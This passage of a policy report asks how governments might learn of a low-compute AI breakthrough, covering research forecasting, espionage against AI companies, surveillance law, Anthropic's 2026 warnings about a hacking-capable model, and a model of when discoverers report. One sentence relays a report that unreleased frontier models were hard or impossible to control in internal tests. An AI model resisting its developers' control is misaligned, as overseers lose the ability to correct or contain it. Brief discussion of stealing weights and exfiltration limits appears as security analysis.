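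FUSE's founding manager, Dewey Murdick, later recalled that the hardest problem was deciding what would count as success. After consulting likely users, the programme borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. When forecasters predict major storms three days ahead, about a third of their warnings are right, and they miss about half the storms. At that rate, they have to issue 150 warnings to catch 50 storms out of 100.

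Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) tried to beat that standard in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*. They sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 clusters whose papers cite one another. They then predicted which clusters would increase their share of the world's papers by at least 8% a year for three years. They used only four indicators: how recently the cluster had peaked, how new its papers were, whether it had begun citing newer work, and how many of its papers appeared in leading journals.

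In computing, 172 of 3,261 clusters grew that fast after 2014. The method flagged 258 clusters, of which 111 were correct, a precision of 43%. Random choice would have had a precision of about 5%. Eight of the top ten forecasts came true, including software-defined networks and the internet of things.

The group also published ten top forecasts for AI from 2018. The list includes generative adversarial networks (a way of making artificial images), image captioning and hate speech detection. None of the ten labels mentions LLMs or the Transformer, which was by then a year old. Some of the relevant papers may have been in a cluster labelled "word embedding" (representing words as numbers), but the list would have given an official no reason to think that this item would matter more than hate speech detection.

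Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put a similar method into regular use in its Map of Science, which covers 287 million articles. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, by ETO, the CSET team that runs the map, reports a precision of only about 10%. The two figures come from different maps, years and fields, which may explain part of the drop. But as many as 9% of clusters in CSET's historical data grew that fast, so the forecasts may have been barely better than chance.

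CSET has replaced the four indicators with a neural network that uses 141, and it reports that the network is much more accurate. But the network is harder to explain, and FUSE's managers had found that analysts and decision-makers wanted forecasts they could understand.

| Forecasts | Share of warnings that were right | Share of real events caught |
|---|---|---|
| Major storms, three days ahead | 33% | 50% |
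| Klavans and colleagues, computing, from 2014 | 43% | 65% |
| CSET's first model in use, all fields | About 10% | Not published |

The main problem is that the map has no place for something very new, and better statistics would not solve it. CSET last redrew its clusters in 2025, and between redrawings it adds each new paper to an existing cluster. According to ETO's *Documentation*, only papers more than 1,000 days old help to define a cluster, and the software dissolves any cluster with fewer than 50. The first model also made no forecast for a cluster with fewer than 20 papers in the past year. Byrnes expects his breakthrough to go from obscurity to superhuman ability in two years at most, so it could get there before the map had a cluster for it.

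Maps like this are more useful for following fields that a government already cares about. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends"* describes a trial on US Department of Defense research that started from papers already judged relevant and looked for active clusters around them. An analyst who started in 2024 from papers on reinforcement learning for LLMs might well have found *DeepSeekMath* this way.

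LLMs can now read every new paper, including those in clusters too small for statistical analysis. However, *Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI* tested models on 4,760 real scientific events and found that they could identify plausible research directions but could not reliably predict what would happen. If an idea needs little compute, a government could skip the forecast and have AI agents repeat the experiment at larger scale. At a few hundred dollars a trial, testing 1,000 promising papers a year would cost less than one department of satellite photo analysts. Most trials would fail, some of them because a good idea was tested with poor settings.

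### Code and anonymous models

AI models sometimes appear in public before their launch. Developers who want other people to use a new model have to add support for it to shared software, often in public. Support for Alibaba's Qwen3 appeared in a widely used code library in March 2025, about a month before the model's release. Companies also test unreleased models under false names on Chatbot Arena. In late April 2024, users there noticed an unusually good model called "gpt2-chatbot", and two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that it had been testing GPT-4o.

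These signs give a few weeks' warning of a product that its maker is about to announce anyway. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often they are right. Someone who wants to keep a discovery secret does not need shared software or public votes.

Code is more useful for confirming a method after someone has described it. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, posted code that produced similar self-checking behaviour in a small model on a number puzzle, for about $30. A government laboratory could have done the same that week to find out whether the method worked, but this would not have shown whether DeepSeek's accounts were honest.

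### Late recognition and fewer papers

Scientists often overlook important papers for years, and bibliometricians call such papers sleeping beauties. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues studied 22 million papers. For each one, they drew a straight line from its citations in the first year to its citations in the peak year, and measured how far its actual citations fell below that line. They found no clear boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, and late recognition is fairly common. One of the most extreme cases was the 1935 paper by Einstein and two colleagues on what physicists now call entanglement, which received most of its citations after 1990.

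Researchers overlooked GRPO for only eleven months, and they noticed it because of R1's performance rather than a closer reading of the 2024 paper. A researcher quoted in *Scientific American* in 2025 thought R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in LLMs. If even specialists need a working system before they take an idea seriously, an intelligence analyst who spots the idea sooner will have trouble finding an expert who agrees that it matters.

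AI developers are also publishing less about their work. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months before publishing strategically important papers on generative AI. DeepSeek released a few product updates after January 2025 but otherwise largely disappeared from view, according to CTV News, until its paper on R1 came out in *Nature* that September.

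Most leading AI companies withhold their best methods for commercial reasons, so an analyst can infer far less from one more company's silence than Flerov could from the missing fission papers. A small group's early papers may be a better source, since its members have no secret to protect until the method works. DeepSeek, for example, published GRPO when few people outside China had heard of the company.

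## Spying on AI companies: the OpenAI breach and the Google theft

As AI companies publish less, a rival government that wants their methods has to steal them or recruit someone who knows them. The public record contains few such thefts, and it leaves out any that nobody noticed. But two cases from 2022 and 2023, and a third that prosecutors alleged in 2026, show fairly well what an intruder or an insider can get and how long it takes anyone to find out.

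### The intruder in OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from a New York Times article based on two anonymous sources, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

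The public does not know how long the hacker had been reading the forum or who noticed the intrusion. OpenAI has not explained why it thought he was working alone. It may well have been right, but hackers employed by states often pose as criminals or hobbyists, and the FBI could have compared the intrusion with others it knew of. If the company was wrong, a foreign government had read OpenAI researchers' discussions for some time before the American government knew of the breach.

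A staff forum is a very good place to steal ideas from, because researchers use it to say which experiments worked and which failed, though it holds no model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The core of a method like GRPO fits on one line, so a competent laboratory could rebuild it from a few posts. An analyst who cannot judge a new method can still see from the replies that many of OpenAI's researchers are excited about it, which is better evidence than most intelligence services could produce themselves.

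After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said the memo was a reason for his dismissal, which OpenAI denied. The company has since added former NSA head Paul Nakasone to its board. It also disclosed that a suspected Chinese group had emailed its staff in 2024, posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem. The attachments would have let the group take screenshots and copy data, but Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's filters stopped the emails before anyone saw them.

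### What Linwei Ding copied from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He pasted text and screenshots into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google's software, which logged six million uploads and downloads a day, used authors' names and folder locations to recognise sensitive documents, and his method removed both.

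Ding was also building a career in China. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. He presented it to investors in Beijing on 24 November 2023, with a slide claiming he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of tens of thousands of chips.

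Google nearly caught Ding the following week, when it noticed him uploading 66 more files. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Meanwhile, an intern was swiping Ding's badge at the office to make it look as though he was in California. Google had a system for spotting employees whose badge and laptop were in different countries, but it did not flag him.

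At the end of December somebody outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google locked Ding out within about an hour, then searched its logs and found his earlier uploads, the first of which he had made 19 months before. It referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents broke down his door the next morning, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing. The Wire China quotes Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence intelligence official, calling Google's work against insider threats "horrific".

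In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called this the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding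 is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network.

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anybody. The Chinese state could still have learned something from him without sending a spy, because he was trying to sell it his services. He met officials of a government technology zone in Chongqing and a state-owned company in Shanghai. Such buyers might not have understood what he was offering. One Chinese investment firm turned Ding and Rongshu down in 2023 because their pitch lacked the technical details it needed to judge whether the plan would work.

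The files described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. They contained no model weights and, as far as the charges show, no new way of training a model. An expert witness for the defence doubted that anyone could rebuild even part of Google's system from them. They would have been most useful to a company building a huge data centre, and would hardly have helped a government find out whether someone had discovered a method that made such data centres unnecessary.

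In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the software team about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that "knowledge is not", once a person has left the job. Even if Google's software had detected every upload, it would not have detected a former employee explaining a method in conversation.

### The recorder behind the television

In the third case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Company leaders used the room to discuss unpublished research and meet government officials. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder about two days earlier. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman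 Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen. The complaint alleges that he had asked a workplace software tool where executives sat and met, and that security staff later found a second recorder in his bag.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. This time OpenAI had reported the discovery to the bureau (Lacsina, *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*). Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to fly home the day after the arrest. By 19 October prosecutors had not said why he wanted the recordings, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). In November they added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly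 recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

Alfozan's lawyers say that he booked his family's flights for paternity leave before the alleged bugging, and that he planned to return and become an American citizen. He is free on bond awaiting trial, and Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reports that his lawyer looks forward to defending the case. Whether or not he is guilty, somebody put an encrypted recorder in OpenAI's boardroom. If the charge is true, a country with no leading AI company of its own thought it worth trying to hear what OpenAI's executives said in private.

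| Case | Material | Time unnoticed | Who noticed | Would it reveal a new method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Researchers' discussions | Not public | Not public | Very likely |
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Chip and data-centre designs | 19 months | An outsider | Hardly |
| OpenAI conference room, 2026 (alleged) | Executives' conversations | About two days | OpenAI staff | Perhaps in outline |

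Companies may be getting better at detecting spying, but the difference between two days and 19 months is weak evidence of this. A recorder is easier to detect because it is a physical object that a cleaner can find, whereas copying text leaves the original in place.

### What a spy could learn about a small team

A group's messages would be the most useful thing to steal from five people with a new learning method. They would show what the group was trying and, eventually, that the method had begun to work. An intelligence service that read them only before then would probably dismiss the group, so it would have to keep reading for a year or two.

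Stolen code would be better evidence of a breakthrough, since a rival laboratory could run it. Training would take so little computing power that a state with the code would not need to steal the weights. Someone who steals an idea behind a model like GPT-4, by contrast, still needs a large data centre to use it.

The weights would also be unusually easy to steal. DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, while Byrnes's upper estimate for everything a human brain has learned is only 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. In May 2025 Anthropic described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models, so that a thief would need a long time to copy one. Such limits would not slow the theft of 12.5 gigabytes much, and a five-person company probably wouldn't have them.

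A recruited member of the team could supply all of this and explain it. But the team has only five people, so the intelligence service has at most five chances to recruit someone, and a failed attempt would warn the other four. Stealing hardware designs, as Ding did, would reveal nothing because the group would be using ordinary chips.

All of these methods depend on the service having picked the right group. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 groups around the world could plausibly make the discovery, and a service can keep reading the messages of 500. If it chose at random, it would have a 2.5% chance of covering the right one, but no service would choose at random. If it used 400 of its places on the famous companies, their suppliers and their former employees, it would learn much more about AI in general, but its chance of covering any particular one of the remaining groups would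 fall to about 0.5%.

A government could improve its odds by breaking into organisations that hold information about many groups. Investors receive pitches from hundreds of start-ups, and Ding's pitch went to several of the best-known firms in China. Conference organisers hold papers before publication. Companies that host email or code hold data from far more groups, and in June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used his company's systems to attack federal agencies. The staff forum of a large AI company might also help, because its members read widely and sometimes argue about an outsider's odd result. LLMs can sort the stolen text, though they would need to recognise an idea that most experts do not take seriously.

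### What American agencies are told to look for

In July 2025 the White House told agencies, in *America's AI Action Plan*, to prioritise, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. The intelligence services are to work with the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, CAISI and the National Security Council. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, describes their task as assessing what those projects mean for national security.

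Putting scientists in the group is sensible. The Soviet Union had the MAUD report for about a year before Kurchatov read it, whereas CAISI's staff could judge a stolen Chinese paper within days. The weak point is the word "frontier". Officials usually apply it to the companies with the most capable models, and those companies have the most chips. A university group in Hefei with ten H100s would not count as a frontier project until its system worked, and the agencies would want to start reading its email a year before then. The detailed list of intelligence targets is classified and may be broader than the plan.

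In October 2024, President Biden's national security memorandum on AI made gathering intelligence on foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority. Watching foreign spies can reveal what interests them. If a Chinese intelligence service suddenly assigned twenty people to an Oregon start-up that nobody in Washington had heard of, American officials would have good reason to visit it. The government could learn of an American discovery this way, though only after the spies did.

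Prosecutions, by contrast, mostly give officials information about thefts that companies have already caught. The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes another case, in which three engineers are accused of taking secrets from Google and other firms and sending confidential data to places including Iran. The FBI learns a good deal about the suspects from an indictment like this, but very little about which of Google's secrets matter most.

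### Why Washington cannot simply spy on American laboratories

American intelligence agencies have much more freedom to spy on a laboratory in Hangzhou than on one in Oregon. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, lets the FBI collect foreign intelligence inside the United States. Other agencies may do so only in limited circumstances, and never to learn about the domestic activities of "United States persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the country. Agencies may still read what these people and companies publish.

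Private messages are harder to get. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs an order from a special court to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, and it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or the agent of one. An ordinary criminal warrant requires probable cause of a crime. Inventing a learning algorithm is not a crime, and it doesn't make the inventor a foreign agent.

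Short of this, the FBI's guidelines let agents open an "assessment" without evidence of wrongdoing, as long as they have an authorised purpose and are not merely monitoring lawful speech. They can search public records and ask people for interviews, which people may refuse. An agent who had heard a rumour about the start-up in Oregon could therefore go there and ask about it, but could not read the mail of every AI start-up on the West Coast to look for a breakthrough.

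Alfozan has been a permanent resident since 2020, so the rules on Americans protect him too, but the FBI became involved in his case because OpenAI reported what looked like a crime. In 2023 OpenAI reported nothing, and the bureau apparently had no other reason to ask.

### What the Chinese government can demand

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. The law also refers to respecting people's rights, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends, but a Chinese company that refused a request could expect little protection from a court. Since 2021 a separate rule has required technology companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The government could extend this requirement to other kinds of technical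 discovery.

The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more Party members work, so even a group of five researchers might have one. Many such branches do little beyond holding meetings.

Even with these powers, officials need to know whom to ask. The first widely reported sign that China's leaders were interested in DeepSeek came when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with the premier on the day the company released R1, eleven months after it had published GRPO. Local officials in Hangzhou surely knew of the company earlier, and others may have. But there is no public evidence that Beijing understood GRPO's importance before R1 worked, so even with every legal power it could want, it may have recognized it only a little sooner than Washington.

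After that the state took more interest. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing they would reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Such limits make it harder for a researcher to defect, as Pasechnik did, or to let secrets slip at a conference abroad.

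Travel restrictions can also reveal who is doing important work. If a rival intelligence service noticed an unknown researcher cancelling three foreign trips in a row, it could add that person to its list. This would be weak evidence, since people cancel trips for many reasons and a broad ban hides the one person who matters. But Flerov drew the right conclusion from missing papers, which were not much stronger evidence.

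### How well companies could resist a state

The most careful public assessment is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2024. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. The lowest level should stop amateurs. The fourth should stop a leading state's routine operations, which they assumed would involve about 100 people working for a year with $10 million. The fifth should stop that state's highest-priority operations, with perhaps 1,000 people and $1 billion. They thought no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

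The companies do not claim otherwise. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated state-backed ones. This is more persuasive than a critic's opinion because a company has little to gain from admitting it. These assessments are about model weights, which a company can keep on a few closely guarded machines. Ideas are harder to protect because researchers have to discuss them in order to work.

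Aschenbrenner made that argument in *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024. He thought a few years of stolen methods could be worth as much as a data centre ten or a hundred times larger, and predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and no public evidence shows whether he was right. Chinese models stayed some months behind American ones, as one would expect either if China were stealing the methods but short of chips, or if it were stealing nothing and catching up by itself.

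### Whether a rival would hear first

Some people go further and assume that foreign spies know more about American laboratories than the American government does. In March 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote, without giving evidence, that China was probably getting nightly downloads of all the American laboratories' research and code. The argument behind his claim is stronger. A foreign intelligence service can hack an American company, while the American government is limited to asking it questions, and executives who discover the theft have commercial reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

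Since then, however, the largest companies have briefed American officials on some of their work before making it public. OpenAI showed officials its reasoning work before releasing it, and in 2026 the companies told Washington about weaknesses in encryption months before the public heard. A Chinese spy would have had to act quickly to inform Beijing before Washington was briefed. Beijing would then have had to believe the spy, while the companies could send the people who did the work to explain it to American officials.

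A small team, by contrast, may have nobody in Washington to call. The rival government has an advantage here because it can read the team's messages without asking a judge, but only if it has picked that team out of thousands. Most likely, neither government knows for the first year. After that, the rival is somewhat more likely to hear first if the team has ties to a large company or investor that the rival's spies already watch, while the home government is somewhat more likely to hear first if a team member decides to contact it.

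## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: why a discoverer tells the government or keeps quiet

Whether a small team would contact anyone in government depends on what it expects to gain or lose. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, a much larger developer. In early 2026 it found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at breaking into computers, and it warned American officials before announcing the model. Although the model was not a low-compute breakthrough, satellite pictures of data centres could have shown only that Anthropic was training something, and somebody had to use the model to find out how well it could attack a web browser.

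### When Anthropic knew and whom it told

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model, early signs in training suggested very strong general abilities. For the first time, staff spent 24 hours checking an early version's behaviour before opening it to wide use within the company on 24 February.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to attack its models, tried it that month from a wedding in Bali, according to a Bloomberg reconstruction excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. Another excerpt, in Hot Air (2026), describes what followed. Within hours Carlini had many ways into systems used around the world. Back in San Francisco, he found that the model could build break-in tools by itself, including for Linux, the software that runs most servers. His colleague Logan Graham warned Anthropic's executives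 that this was a national security risk.

The public learned of the model by accident, when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. The company confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were already testing it. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026.

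Anthropic made its planned announcement on 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The company gave the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others so that they could repair their software first, instead of selling it to everyone.

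| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had learned of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Wide internal use begins | Anthropic's staff |
| By 26 March | Customers test it; Fortune finds the draft | Some customers, then the public in outline |
| By 29 March | Anthropic gives private warnings | Top American officials |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | Everyone |
| 7 and 8 May | Anthropic briefs federal agencies | Agencies' technology chiefs, in detail |
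| Mid-May | Anthropic briefs a House committee | Lawmakers on homeland security, in detail |

The date of the first warning is not public. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials before the April launch, including at the cybersecurity agency CISA. Forecast International's *Anthropic's "Mythos" Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, was briefed too. The government's top officials were warned at most 33 days after 24 February, and perhaps much sooner. It is unclear whether the warnings began before the leak. If they didn't, officials in Beijing may have learned of the model from Fortune as early as anyone in the White House heard of it.

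It is less clear when Britain learned of the model. Anthropic writes in the system card that government organisations tested it, but doesn't say which or when. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* mentions briefings in both countries around the time of the announcement. Britain's AI Security Institute did test the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

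### How large the jump was

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), Epoch AI distinguished the skill of finding a flaw from that of writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to measure exploit writing. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some outsiders saw no jump.

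Evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running them. In curl, a code library that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

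So the private warnings were accurate about the more dangerous half of the claim. Published trends would have led an official to expect exploits this good around November, but Anthropic gave its warning in March.

### What Washington did with the information

The information spread unevenly inside the government. Two weeks after the announcement, some agencies were using the model but CISA had no access to it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A person familiar with several intelligence agencies told Defense One (2026) that the agencies wanted secure code and wanted to use AI to find weaknesses in networks. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that the briefings for technology chiefs and the House committee came only in May.

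Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A judge then blocked that designation. According to Business Reporter, co-founder Jack Clark said in April that the dispute should not stop the company from discussing Mythos with the government, because "the government has to know about this stuff", and promised to discuss the next models too. Later that week the chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House, which wanted wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

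Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the government ordered the company to limit its most powerful models to American nationals, which shut out many of Anthropic's own employees, according to Albergotti (2026) in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Anthropic switched both models off. The Commerce Department had used export controls, and the law firm Mayer Brown calls their extension to AI models unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

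OpenAI faced similar pressure. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration asked the company to release GPT-5.6 in stages and let officials approve access customer by customer. By mid-July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

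No public evidence shows that Anthropic's openness in March led to the June order. The order covered models the company was already selling, so keeping quiet would have protected Anthropic only if it had also given up selling them. A small discoverer reading the news that summer might still have concluded that contact with the US government was risky.

### The stronger models that companies have not released

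*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Nobody has published an account of what officials knew about these models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. The companies had also told officials that summer about their progress on breaking encryption. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports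 that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American systems were secure, so officials knew that new models were coming. Because of that request, Britain, a close ally, may learn about new models later than it used to.

Some politicians seem to have known less. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes how leading Democrats demanded new restrictions the day after the Axios article. Their alarm is weak evidence that nobody had briefed them, since politicians also react to things they already know. Representative Greg Casar had been asking Anthropic about its models' security incidents since August. In a follow-up letter from his office, he complained that the company had not fully answered his questions, including about what it had disclosed to any government body.

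Anyone could also have inferred from the models' results that stronger models existed. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. A secret system might produce unusual results like these, but in this case the companies chose to publicize them.

Governments have so far heard about most new models because a company was about to release them. If companies stop releasing their best models, governments will no longer hear about them this way. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it covered models that nobody planned to sell.

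### Reasons to report and reasons to conceal

Fear of misuse seems to have mattered a great deal to Anthropic, judging by Graham's warning. Reporting also serves a company's own interests. The company can point to its warning if something goes wrong, and in some places it may have a legal duty to report. It can ask the government for help against foreign spies, whom RAND thought no company could resist alone. It may also win contracts, and it can get public credit for acting responsibly.

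A discoverer can secure some of the credit without revealing the details. For unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had it in April. Szilard's 1939 plan for delayed printing had the same aim.

Discoverers usually keep quiet to protect a lead over rivals. Clark didn't expect Anthropic's lead to last. He told an audience in April that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that openly downloadable Chinese models would follow a year to a year and a half later (Fortune, 2026). A discoverer who expects rivals to catch up within months loses little by disclosing the discovery. Someone with a breakthrough that needs little computing power might expect a longer lead, because few others would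 be looking in the same place. But if a rival did find the method, it could catch up without having to build anything.

After June 2026, a discoverer can reasonably fear seizure, and American inventors also risk secrecy orders. Leaks are another danger, because every briefing adds people who might talk, and a method that needs little computing power may be short enough to pass on in conversation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it.

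Some discoverers would trust government scientists with their finding but not politicians. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that staff at CAISI, now called CAISSI, were informally reporting to a White House office. A discoverer who distrusts the president may therefore hesitate to tell the scientists as well.

### A decision rule

These reasons fit into a simple comparison. Let V be what the discovery is worth to its owner as long as he or she controls it. Let s be the chance of losing that control after staying silent, for example because a spy steals the method or somebody else finds it. Let r be the chance of losing control after reporting, whether to a government order, a leak or a thief. B is the benefit of reporting minus its costs, including whatever the discoverer would pay to prevent misuse. P is the expected penalty for concealment. Then:

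Value of reporting = (1 − r)V + B

Value of silence = (1 − s)V − P

The discoverer should report if B + P is greater than (r − s)V, meaning that the benefits and the avoided penalty outweigh the extra risk of losing the discovery. If government protection reduces the risk of theft enough that r is below s, the discoverer should report even without a reward.

The numbers in this example are invented. A start-up values its discovery at $100 million. It sees a 20% chance of losing control of the discovery if it stays silent and a 45% chance if it reports. Reporting would bring $3 million in contracts and security help after legal costs, and there is no penalty for silence. A safe harbour is a law promising that officials will not seize or restrict a discovery because its owner reported it, and will keep the report confidential. In this example, it lowers the chance of losing control after reporting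 from 45% to 20%.

| Situation | Chance of loss after reporting | Value of reporting | Value of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45% | $58 million | $80 million | Silence |
| $10 million reward | 45% | $68 million | $80 million | Silence |
| Safe harbour | 20% | $83 million | $80 million | Report |
| Safe harbour that the start-up half trusts | 32.5% | $70.5 million | $80 million | Silence |

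A reward alone would change the start-up's choice only if it exceeded $22 million. The safe harbour changes it without any payment, but only if the start-up is more than 88% sure that officials will keep their promise, and an unpublished order on a Friday evening gives it no reason to be that sure.

Fixed rewards also work less well for bigger discoveries. If V were $10 billion and the other numbers stayed the same, the reward would have to be about $2.5 billion. The safe harbour would still work at that value because it removes the extra risk. Byrnes's breakthrough would be worth far more than $10 billion to anyone who understood it, so a government that wants to hear about it should worry more about trust than prize money.

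The rule leaves out timing. A discoverer who is unsure will tend to wait, because they can still report next month but cannot take back a report. The wait could use up much of the two years that Byrnes allows.

### Five kinds of discoverer

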